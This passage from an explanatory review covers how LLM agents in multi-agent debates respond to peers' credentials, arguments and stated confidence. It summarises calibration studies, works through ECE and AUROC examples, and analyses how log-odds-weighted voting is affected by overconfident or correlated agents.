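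Soffer and colleagues ran the credential tests only on models that had to answer without reasoning first. In the rest of their study, letting the models reason first cut the basic rate from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of labels such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". Nobody has shown that a credential would matter as much in a debate whose agents reason before they answer.

A label that does claim expertise has a larger effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions with an added line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". In other versions, the nine were friends or other language models. The table shows how often the models gave the group's answer when it was wrong.

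| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning in several steps (StrategyQA) | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other models. In a second experiment, one person and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their first answers, but when they did, they sided with an expert 81% to 95% of the time, depending on the questions, and with a friend only 28% to 40% of the time.

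The supposed experts were right exactly as often as chance, but the models could not have known this because they saw each question separately. Someone who hears that nine experts agree has good reason to reconsider. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to a source's supposed expertise, but not that they give it too much weight.

Soffer and colleagues found that models followed AI participants more than human ones (17.4% against 11.8%), which seems to contradict the preference for human experts. The two results are compatible if models rank experts above other AI systems, and other AI systems above people with no stated expertise. Bajaj and Tiganj left confidence, among other signals, for future work, so their results can't show whether models would follow a hesitant expert over a confident friend.

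### What the peer argues, and at what length

Agents in a debate usually read reasons as well as answers. To find out how much the reasons add, Hao and colleagues showed agents a single peer who backed a wrong answer, and varied how the peer presented it. The peer either gave the answer alone, asserted that it was correct, surrounded it with generic text (for example, that the option "fits the overall context of the question"), or supported it with plausible but mistaken reasoning about the question itself. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer over 500 cases.

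| The peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Answer and generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Answer and mistaken reasoning | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Mistaken reasoning raised adoption by 17 to 31 points over the bare answer and was the most persuasive message for all three models. Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the peer's answer and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. Because generic text contains no real reasons, its effect on GPT-4o suggests that the model responded partly to the appearance of an argument.

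The second row is the closest these studies come to testing confident wording, because the message adds only an assertion. The assertion made no difference to GPT-4o, though the margin of error (from 5.8 points lower to 6.4 higher) leaves room for a modest effect. With Qwen3-Plus it added 14 points. Hao and colleagues don't report a margin of error for that comparison, but their margins for other Qwen3-Plus comparisons are 4 to 7 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. This result counts somewhat against the view that confidence is a minor cause, because a bare claim to be right moved Qwen3-Plus almost as much as adding reasoning to the claim did.

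The comparisons between rows are more reliable than the percentages themselves. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had seemed likely to give up a correct answer. The prompts also told each model that it had earlier given the right answer, although GPT-4o had done so in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o had first chosen the same wrong answer that the peer now backed, so its frequent agreement is not surprising.

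Each step also made the messages longer by 100 tokens or more (a token is a word or part of a word). Length might persuade on its own, as it can among people, who sometimes take the most talkative member of a group for the most competent. Ko and colleagues tested this with a single adversary that defended a wrong answer in anything from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about social stereotypes, longer arguments lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by about 3 to 4 points. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points when the question contained enough information to settle the answer, and almost nothing when it didn't. But three paragraphs usually hold more reasons than one sentence, so the test can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

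Ko and colleagues also varied how capable the adversaries were, on the theory that a better model writes arguments that show more expertise. Adversaries running on Qwen2.5 14B did more damage to a Qwen2.5 7B agent than copies of that agent did and, on several tasks, more than adversaries running on GPT-4o. Arguments from a model's own family may therefore be especially persuasive to it.

In their last experiment, one adversary stressed its experience and expertise, another presented formal logic and evidence, and a third appealed to emotion. None of these styles hurt Qwen2.5 7B more than plain arguments did. Qwen2.5 14B lost accuracy on exam questions when the adversary stressed its expertise or logic. On stereotype questions, every style reduced the 14B model's accuracy, by up to 7 points, when the question lacked the information needed to settle the answer, but none did when the question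 supplied it. An adversary that stresses its expertise probably sounds confident, but it also makes a claim about its credentials, so the result could support either view.

### When agents can see each other's confidence

Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, tested what debating agents gain from seeing one another's confidence scores. Their agents solved logic puzzles in which each player is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. Three agents first assigned a role to every player and gave each assignment a confidence score from 1 to 10. They then argued about one player at a time, revised their answers and took a majority vote. Normally the scores stayed hidden, but in one version the agents could see them.

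Across 745 debates, the researchers estimated how each feature of a debate affected the share of roles that the group got right. Visible scores were associated with a gain of 2.3 percentage points (standard error 1.7) and with slightly steadier agreement, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale (standard error 1.5). Neither result is statistically significant. Each extra agent added 6.6 points to the share of correct roles, and groups that began with more accurate answers did much better at the end.

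This is the most direct evidence that showing confidence changes little, but it is weaker than it looks. The data are consistent with an effect of up to about 5 points in either outcome. More importantly, the study measured whether the group did better, not whether agents followed confident peers. Agents could have a strong tendency to follow confident peers and barely change the group's accuracy, if the peers they followed were right about as often as wrong.

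The choice of models also made any effect of showing the scores hard to detect. The experiment with visible scores used the standard team, whose three models all had a medium level of average confidence. An agent could therefore have learned little from the scores about which colleague was generally the most confident, though scores could still differ from one player to the next. Hiding the scores also removed only the numbers, since in both versions the agents could read each other's arguments, including any words such as "clearly" or "perhaps".

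The same debates give clearer evidence about the effect of numbers. Agents that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time, but those that began in a wrong majority seldom recovered. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 34% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in as few as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed the sound arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time, though this is partly because sound reasoning about a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer.

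### An experiment that would settle it

Numbers, labels and arguments clearly influence agents, but confidence may influence them too. The two views disagree on whether a peer's certainty would still matter if its answer, argument, message length and source stayed the same.

To answer this, researchers could extend the earlier test of "definitely" against "may be" into a factorial experiment. Such an experiment combines every version of one factor with every version of the others, so that researchers can see the effect of each factor alone and whether it depends on the rest. For a four-peer debate, it might use these versions:

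| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Certainty of the peers who disagree | "The answer may be five"; "The answer is five"; "The answer is definitely five" |
| Argument | None; generic text; reasoning about the question |
| Source | No label; "a domain expert" |
| Number of peers who disagree | One of four; three of four |

Comparing the reasoning with generic text of the same length would show the effect of content, and comparing generic text with no text would show the effect of length. The peers who agree with the agent would always use the neutral wording.

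These factors make 36 versions of each debate. The researchers could use 500 questions that the agent first answered correctly, with the disagreeing peers giving a wrong answer, and 500 that it first got wrong, with the peers giving the right one. Each model would then give 36,000 answers. This would not be expensive, since Hao and colleagues spent about $500 on more than 40,000 answers in their main experiments with GPT-4o. Each level of certainty would appear in 12,000 answers, so even a difference of a few percentage points should be visible, although reusing questions makes these answers less informative than answers to 12,000 different questions.

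It would also help to have the agent answer each question again with no peers, so that researchers can subtract the changes it would have made anyway. Where a model's probabilities are available, researchers could record how far each message shifts them, because a peer's certainty may weaken an agent's view without changing its answer. Bajaj and Tiganj measured these shifts in Llama 3.3 70B using log-odds, a scale on which equal steps multiply the odds by equal amounts. Nine experts who gave a wrong answer moved the model 8.0 units towards it, compared with 3.7 for nine other language models and 2.3 for nine friends.

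If the view of Cho and colleagues is right, agents should yield to "definitely" clearly more than to "may be" in most of the 36 versions. If the rival view is right, the two wordings should have nearly the same effect, while the expert label and the number of peers make large differences. A mixed result seems quite likely, with certainty mattering most when the peer gives no reasons, as Pulford and colleagues' results with shapes and faces suggest for people. Agents that exchange answers without reasons might then depend on stated confidence much more than agents that exchange arguments.

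Existing studies have covered most of the other factors, but few have varied certainty.

| Study | Number of peers | Source | Argument | Peer's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Varied | No label | Varied, along with length | Bare answer or an assertion, never a hedge |
| Ko and colleagues | Varied | Capability of the peers' model | Length and style varied | Not varied separately |
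| Soffer and colleagues | Varied | Credentials and group labels | None | Not shown |
| Bajaj and Tiganj | Varied | Experts, friends or models | None | Not shown |
| Wu and colleagues | Three or four agents | No label | Whatever the agents wrote | Scores hidden or visible |

Hao and colleagues come closest. Their one-peer experiment, whose code is public, already holds the question, the wrong answer and the source fixed. It lacks a hedged message, a version that puts the same reasoning in hedged and assertive words, and the early answer that *Who Convinced Whom?* collects before an agent starts to reason.

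## Whether an agent's stated certainty tracks its accuracy

If that experiment found that agents yield more to "definitely" than to "may be", whether this is a mistake would depend on whether agents that write "definitely" are right more often than those that write "may be".

### Two measures worked out on ten answers

Researchers usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, and in each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

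ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ₖ is the number of answers in bin *k*, *a*ₖ is the share of those that are right, and *c*ₖ is their average confidence. A perfectly calibrated speaker has an ECE of 0.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a listener would accept as the listener lowers the confidence they demand. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

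AUROC = (*W* + ½*T*) / (*R* × *F*)

*R* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives *R* × *F* pairs. *W* is the number of pairs in which the right answer had more confidence, and *T* is the number in which both answers had the same confidence. The score is 0.5 if confidence carries no information and 1 if every right answer had more confidence than every wrong one.

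Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets six right.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 75% | 5 | 2 | 3 |

In the upper bin, the agent states 95% confidence and gets 80% of its answers right. In the lower bin, it states 75% confidence and gets 40% right. With half the answers in each bin, the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.25.

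Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher stated confidence in 12 of them (four right answers at 95% against three wrong ones at 75%), the two are tied in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

If the agent had stated its confidence 20 points lower on every answer, the ECE would drop to 0.10, but the AUROC would stay at 0.71 because the ranking of the answers by confidence would not change.

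The ECE also depends on the bins. With the lower claims of 75% and 55%, putting all ten answers into one bin gives an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The ECE halves to 0.05 because underconfidence on some answers cancels overconfidence on others. Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method comes out best, so small differences between published figures mean little.

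### A debate that both sides expect to win

Both measures require the researcher to know which answers are right. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) detects overconfidence without an answer key by having models argue for and against a policy and state their chances of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100%. If both debaters claim 75%, at least one is overconfident, whoever wins.

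Ten models available in early 2025 held 60 debates on six motions. Each debate had an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the models privately rated their chance of winning from 0 to 100. They wrote their opening speeches before seeing anything from the other side.

Prasad and Nguyen then ran three versions in which each model debated a copy of itself. In one, they told the models only that the opponent was equally capable. In another, they added that the chance of winning was exactly 50%. In the last, they let the models see each other's ratings.

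| Debate | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies, told they were equally capable | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Copies, able to see each other's ratings | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 |

If debaters were calibrated, their stated chances of winning would average 50% in every condition. One debater can have good reason to expect better odds, but its opponent should then expect worse ones. For example, panels of AI judges gave the win to the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time, so the side supporting it should have expected to win about 30% of the time. Yet in 61.7% of debates between different models, both sides ended the debate putting their own chance of winning above 75%.

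The models seem to have treated the number as a probability, although the prompt asked them to think of it as a bet in dollars, and someone with a 60% chance might sensibly stake more than 60 dollars. Models told that their chance was 50% opened with an average of exactly 50.0, though even their numbers had drifted upwards by the end.

These ratings compare a model with a rival, so they are closer to measuring overplacement than most measurements of language models are. If the models had followed the confidence heuristic, seeing an opponent's rating of 70 should have made them less sure, but ratings rose almost as much when they were visible (10.7 points) as when they were hidden (11.1). Debaters have opposed interests, though, so they have little reason to believe each other, just as a customer has little reason to believe a car dealer.

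Two changes to the prompt reduced the rise. Confidence rose by 6.7 points when the prompt described the opponent (still a copy) as highly skilled, and by only 3.1 points, from 67.0 to 70.1, when it told models to consider why the opponent might win. Models apparently can take the other side's case into account, but don't do it enough unless asked.

### Ten copies that are nearly always certain

When agents cooperate on a question with a known answer, their stated certainty can be much further from their accuracy. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tested teams of ten copies of a small open model on school maths problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard). The agents answered, then revised their answers twice after reading their peers' answers, confidence and shortened reasoning. In a self-correction condition,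 they revised without seeing their peers' responses, and in another condition they read reasoning about unrelated problems.

The worst result came from Ministral-3-8B on the maths problems. After debate, its agents stated an average confidence of 98.1 but got 14.4% of their answers right. The ECE is at least as large as the gap between these two averages, so it was at least 0.837. The table shows this gap for each team, and how much more confident agents were, on average, when right than when wrong.

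| Questions and model | Confidence after debate | Accuracy after debate | Right minus wrong, debate | Right minus wrong, self-correction | Right minus wrong, unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 56.1% | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.1 | 14.4% | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 89.3 | 36.9% | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1 | 59.9% | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
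| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 98.9 | 59.0% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 84.7 | 43.8% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |

The difference in stated confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction in all six comparisons, averaging 2.5 points after debate and 4.7 after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to agents conforming to their peers. But the difference also averaged about 2.5 points when agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, so reading any extra text may shrink it as much as reading peers' answers does.

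The program listed each agent's peers in descending order of confidence. An agent may give more weight to whatever it reads first, so this order could give a confident but wrong peer more influence. A researcher could also mistake a preference for the first message for a preference for confident peers.

The agents' confidence scores varied too little to be much use for sorting. Before the agents saw any peers, 78% to 96% of their scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents gave the same score, so the program's arbitrary tie-breaking rule set the order. Confidence was also only weakly related to correctness, with correlations from 0.02 to 0.17.

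On MMLU-Hard, Qwen agents gave the first-listed peer's answer 79.1% of the time and the majority's answer 85.5% of the time. The two sets of answers overlap heavily because the first peer usually belonged to the majority. These figures can't show that agents deferred to confidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna left a test with randomly ordered peers for later work.

### What discussion does to confidence

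Rising confidence can be justified when agents cooperate, since independent agreement is evidence. But the rise is useful to a listener only if it is larger when the group is right than when it is wrong.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked confidence in discussions among three to seven agents running on open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters. The tasks included medical, financial and ethical questions. From the second round, agents saw each other's answers, explanations and confidence scores. Average confidence rose by 5.54 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and by 10.49 points in those that ended with a wrong one.

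Subtracting these rises from the final figures gives the approximate starting points.

| | Ended right | Ended wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 87.6 | 78.9 | 8.7 |
| Final round | 93.1 | 89.3 | 3.8 |

Confidence was therefore a better guide before the discussion than after it. The larger rise in wrong groups doesn't mean that being wrong makes agents surer, since those groups started lower and had more room to rise. Right groups closed 45% of the distance to 100, and wrong groups closed 50%. Discussion seems to have pushed both towards certainty at a similar rate, which narrowed the gap in confidence between them.

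The rise in an agent's confidence after it switched answers was somewhat more informative, averaging 10.56 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 7.42 points in those that ended with a wrong one. Pitre and colleagues advise designers not to use self-reported confidence alone to decide which agent to trust or when to stop a debate. The figures support that advice, but they don't show that the scores are worthless. Part of the difference between groups may come from some sets of questions being easier than others.

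### Stated against implicit confidence

Agents' behaviour may indicate their accuracy better than their stated confidence scores do. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues studied, groups that agreed in the first round were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. This comparison relies only on when the groups agreed. It is similar to asking one model the same question several times and checking whether its answers match, except that the groups often included different models.

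How often a model repeats its answer now predicts accuracy better than its stated confidence for some models but not others. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared the two measures, using ten samples per question to calculate how often a model repeated its answer.

| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, repetition | ECE, stated | ECE, repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
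| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the oldest of the four models, consistency across ten runs predicted accuracy better than stated confidence did. For the other three, asking the model how confident it was gave a higher AUROC at about a tenth of the cost. One possible reason is that a stronger model that misunderstands a question tends to make the same mistake in all ten runs, so its wrong answers look as consistent as its right ones.

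Stated confidence and repetition also carry partly different information. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested each measure alone and the two combined on mathematics questions. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the combination separated right from wrong answers best.

Stated confidence is a useful signal when its AUROC is 0.8 or more. A listener who relied on it to pick between one right and one wrong answer would choose correctly about four times out of five. The signal was weaker in two further comparisons in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, where its AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.75 across the same four models. The ECE of stated confidence in these comparisons stayed below 0.08 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but ranged from 0.16 to 0.39 for the other three.

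Agents have even more difficulty judging their own accuracy on long tasks. Lin and colleagues had agents running on four models report their confidence during tasks of up to 50 steps. These reports did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

### How far the results on small models extend

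Ministral's extreme overconfidence is not typical of larger recent models. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) had models answer up to 600 questions each and state their confidence. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83% | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 77% | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 0.198 |
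| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55% | 0.344 |

The best models' confidence differed from their accuracy by 7 to 9 percentage points on average, though a human tester had a lower calibration error than any model. Newer models aren't always better calibrated, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calibration doesn't simply follow accuracy either, since Claude Opus 4.6 was barely more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 but had half the calibration error.

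*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reached a similar conclusion by having models fill gaps in proofs. Only GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a respectable expected calibration error, of 0.12 to 0.13, and only 41% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were right. The paper concludes that scale and reasoning ability alone do not produce calibration, and that models very likely need training aimed at uncertainty or other changes in how they learn.

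According to Lin and colleagues, Saurav Kadavath and others found in 2022 that sufficiently large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions when suitably prompted, but that training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable. Such an effect would help explain why two models of similar ability can differ so much in calibration, as the two versions of Claude Opus do.

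Even a strong recent model can report high confidence in nearly all its answers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested agents that answer questions from evidence. In one condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 to 100, averaging 98.5, and 82.9% of them were right. When the evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers in that band, of which 81.4% were right, and five below it, of which one was right. Its low confidence was informative but rare, and 22 of its 26 wrong answers in that version had a confidence of 90 or more. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, spread its answers more widely across the confidence bands.

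At least one frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore also fails to vary its confidence, but it is right much more often, so "98%" is off by about 16 points instead of 84. It is less clear whether the effects of discussion also extend to frontier models. The 2026 results on these models come from agents that answer alone, and well-calibrated answers to factual questions don't guarantee well-calibrated views of a debate. Prasad and Nguyen found no link between a model's overconfidence in debate and its size, its benchmark scores or whether it was a reasoning model, which is some reason to expect rising confidence in newer models too. But the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

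### People on the same questions

People are overconfident too, so the difference between people and models is what matters for the confidence heuristic. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave yes-or-no reasoning questions to five models and to people recruited online. They generated the questions by algorithm so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training.

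People got 66% of the questions right and estimated that they had got 70% right, overestimating their accuracy by about 4 points. The models overestimated theirs by 20 points (OpenAI's o1) to 60 points (GPT-3.5), although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as accurate as the people.

The models' confidence did help predict their accuracy. When GPT-4o or o1 was 10 points less confident, it was about 25 points less likely to be right. The three most accurate models were right about 80% to 86% of the time when fully confident. At 90% confidence, GPT-4o and o1 would then be right only about 55% to 61% of the time. A listener should therefore expect a small drop in a model's confidence to mean a larger drop in its accuracy.

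People were right 81% of the time when they claimed to be 100% sure, about as often as GPT-4o, and 54% of the time when they claimed to be 50% sure. Their accuracy fell by only about half a point for each one-point drop in confidence, and they chose "50:50" for nearly 35% of their answers. When a colleague says "I'm not sure," they are roughly guessing. The models seldom expressed that much doubt, so a listener used to people would misread them.

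Sun and colleagues also tested human listeners by showing some a model's answer and others the answer with the model's stated confidence, then letting them revise their own answers. Both groups became more accurate, by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more, so overconfidence grew by 4.2 points among those who saw only the answer and by 7.6 points among those who also saw the model's confidence. Adding the model's confidence mainly made people surer and did not significantly improve their accuracy.

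### Choosing between agents on one question

Most of these measures compare answers to different questions, but agents in a debate all answer the same one. Suppose three agents are each 95% sure of an easy question, which they all get right, and 60% sure of a hard one, which they all get wrong. The AUROC over the six answers is a perfect 1, yet the scores don't help anyone choose among the agents. To find out whether to follow the surest agent, a researcher should compare confidence only between agents who answered the same question, one correctly and the other incorrectly.

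The teams of identical copies in *The Cost of Consensus* had almost no such signal, since most agents in a team gave the same score. Scores vary more in teams of different models, but part of the variation reflects how each model uses the scale. Sun and colleagues found that the five models stated similar levels of confidence despite large differences in accuracy, so an agent on GPT-3.5 would have sounded about as sure as one on o1. Because of its habit, GPT-5.6 Sol would nearly always sound surer in a debate with a model that uses the whole scale, whether or not it was more likely to be right.

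## How miscalibrated confidence changes a group's answer, and what corrects it

GPT-5.6 Sol's habit can do harm in a debate only when more confident agents have more influence, either because their peers yield to them or because the program gives their votes more weight. Weighted voting is easier to analyse than yielding, because one can work out what the weights should be and how much harm a wrong weight does.

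### The best weight for a vote

Suppose several agents answer a yes-or-no question, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. Agent *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ whichever answer is correct, and the agents make their errors independently. The agent votes yes with probability *p*ᵢ if the correct answer is yes and 1 − *p*ᵢ if it is no, so a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by *p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ), and a no vote divides them by the same number.

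The group should answer yes if the odds are above 1 after all the votes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, so the group should answer yes if

Σ log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) over the yes voters > Σ log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) over the no voters

The best weight for a vote is therefore log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the agent's *log-odds*. With natural logarithms, an agent that is right half the time gets a weight of 0, one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one that is right 99% of the time gets 4.60.

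A program that doesn't know the agents' accuracy might use their stated confidence instead. Suppose agents A and B are each right 70% of the time and state 70% confidence, while agent C is right 60% of the time and always states 95%.

| Agent | Right | States | Best weight | Weight from stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| C | 60% | 95% | 0.41 | 2.94 |

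With weights from stated confidence, A and B have a combined weight of 1.69 and C has 2.94, so C decides every question. The group is then right 60% of the time, which is worse than A alone. A simple majority vote is right when A and B are both right (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or when exactly one of them is right and C is also right (0.42 × 0.6 = 0.252), for a total of 74.2%. The best weights produce the same decisions as a majority vote here, because no agent's best weight exceeds the sum of the other two.

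C's overconfidence doesn't lower the group's accuracy until C's stated confidence exceeds 84.5%. Above that, its stated odds exceed (0.7 / 0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, and C overrules the other two. If C claims 80%, the group is still right 74.2% of the time, but if it claims 85%, the group's accuracy drops to 60%.

The simplest form of confidence-weighted voting adds up the percentages. C then has 0.95 against 1.40 for A and B, so it can't overrule them. This limits the damage from one overconfident agent, but it also gives too little weight to an agent that really is right 95% of the time. Under log-odds weighting, an agent that claims 100% gets infinite weight, so the program has to cap the scores. Most first scores from the small models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested were exactly 100, so the cap would be needed constantly.

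### Overconfidence that everyone shares

If every agent's log-odds are too high by the same factor, the group's decisions don't change. Doubling every weight doubles the total on each side, so the larger total stays larger. Doubling the log-odds of honest versions of A, B and C would raise their claimed confidence from 70%, 70% and 60% to about 84%, 84% and 69%, and the majority would still decide.

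Doubling the weights does change how sure the group seems. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, the honest weights give yes a probability of 78%, and the doubled weights give it 93%. The group chooses the same answer either way, but with the doubled weights, a person who relies on its stated certainty would be misled.

However, the inflation has to be equal in log-odds. Adding the same number of percentage points to everyone's confidence can change a decision. If two agents at 55% oppose one at 62%, the best weights favour the single agent, by 0.49 to 0.40. Adding 30 points to each gives 85%, 85% and 92%, and the pair wins by 3.47 to 2.44. Different models are unlikely to inflate their confidence equally by any measure, since models of very different accuracy often state similar confidence, as the last section noted.

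### What confidence can add to a vote

Majority voting does as well as the best weights in the example of A, B and C because each agent's accuracy is the same on every question. Confidence can improve on majority voting when it shows which questions an agent knows.

Suppose each of three agents knows half of the subjects, and which subjects one agent knows is independent of which the others know. An agent is right 90% of the time on subjects it knows and 50% of the time on the rest, where it guesses, so it is right 70% of the time overall. A plain majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If the agents honestly state their confidence as 90% or 50%, a vote weighted by stated confidence gives the guesses no weight, and the group is right 85.9% of the time.

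If the agents exaggerate, stating 99% when they know and 80% when they guess, their weights become 4.60 and 1.39. One agent that knows still outweighs two that guess, so the group is still right 85.9% of the time even though every agent is badly calibrated. If they all say 95% on every question, the group's accuracy falls back to 78.4%. A weighted vote can stay accurate despite quite poor calibration if the agents tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

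### When agents make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule counts each vote as independent evidence. Suppose a group has three copies of one model, which is right 60% of the time, and one copy of a different model, which is right 75% of the time. The three copies always give the same answer. Whenever the two models disagree, the rule gives the copies 3 × 0.405 = 1.22 and the other model 1.10, so the copies win and the group is right 60% of the time. Since the copies together provide only one vote's worth of evidence, they should get 0.405 in total. The other model would then decide, and the group would be right 75% of the time. Every agent in this example reports its accuracy correctly, so better calibration wouldn't help.

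Copies rarely agree so completely, but some overlap is normal, especially once agents have read each other's reasoning. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, estimated the overlap between pairs of debating models. They combined the two agents' confidence by adding log-odds when the agents agreed and subtracting when they disagreed, then found the scaling factor that made the combined confidence fit the results on validation questions. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65, so the two agents' evidence was typically worth about two thirds as much as independent evidence.

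Applying the factor roughly halved the expected calibration error, from 0.100 to 0.055 when confidence was based on the models' probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 when the models stated their confidence. The factor didn't change which answers the pairs gave, because it shrank all the evidence equally. To fix the example with three copies, a program would have to discount the copies' votes more than the other model's.

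### A pair that shares honest confidence

People face the same problem of combining votes when they talk. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of people two brief displays of striped patches. One display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others, and each person guessed which one. If they disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint answer. The researchers measured the *sensitivity* of each person and of the pair, which is how sharply choices improve as the contrast difference grows.

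They compared four models of what partners might share. In the table, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two people's sensitivities. The last two columns show the pair's sensitivity divided by that of its better member, so values above 1 mean that the pair does better than either person alone.

| What the partners share | Pair's sensitivity | Weaker member 80% as sensitive | Weaker member 20% as sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
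| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Choices, plus feedback showing who is better | The larger of *s*₁ and *s*₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2 | 1.27 | 0.85 |
| The impression itself and how reliable it is | √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²) | 1.28 | 1.02 |

The formula for sharing confidence follows from treating confidence as the strength of a person's impression divided by the usual size of that person's perceptual noise. On this scale both people have noise of size 1. Adding the two impressions adds the signals, which gives *s*₁ + *s*₂, and combines the two independent noises into noise of size √2. The pair then beats its better member only if

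(*s*ₘᵢₙ + *s*ₘₐₓ) / √2 > *s*ₘₐₓ, or equivalently *s*ₘᵢₙ / *s*ₘₐₓ > √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

If the weaker member of a pair is less than about 41% as sensitive as the stronger one, the pair does worse than the stronger member would alone, even though both report their confidence accurately. Noise sometimes gives the weaker member a strong impression. That member is then sincerely sure, and the pair gives the impression as much weight as an equally strong one from the other member.

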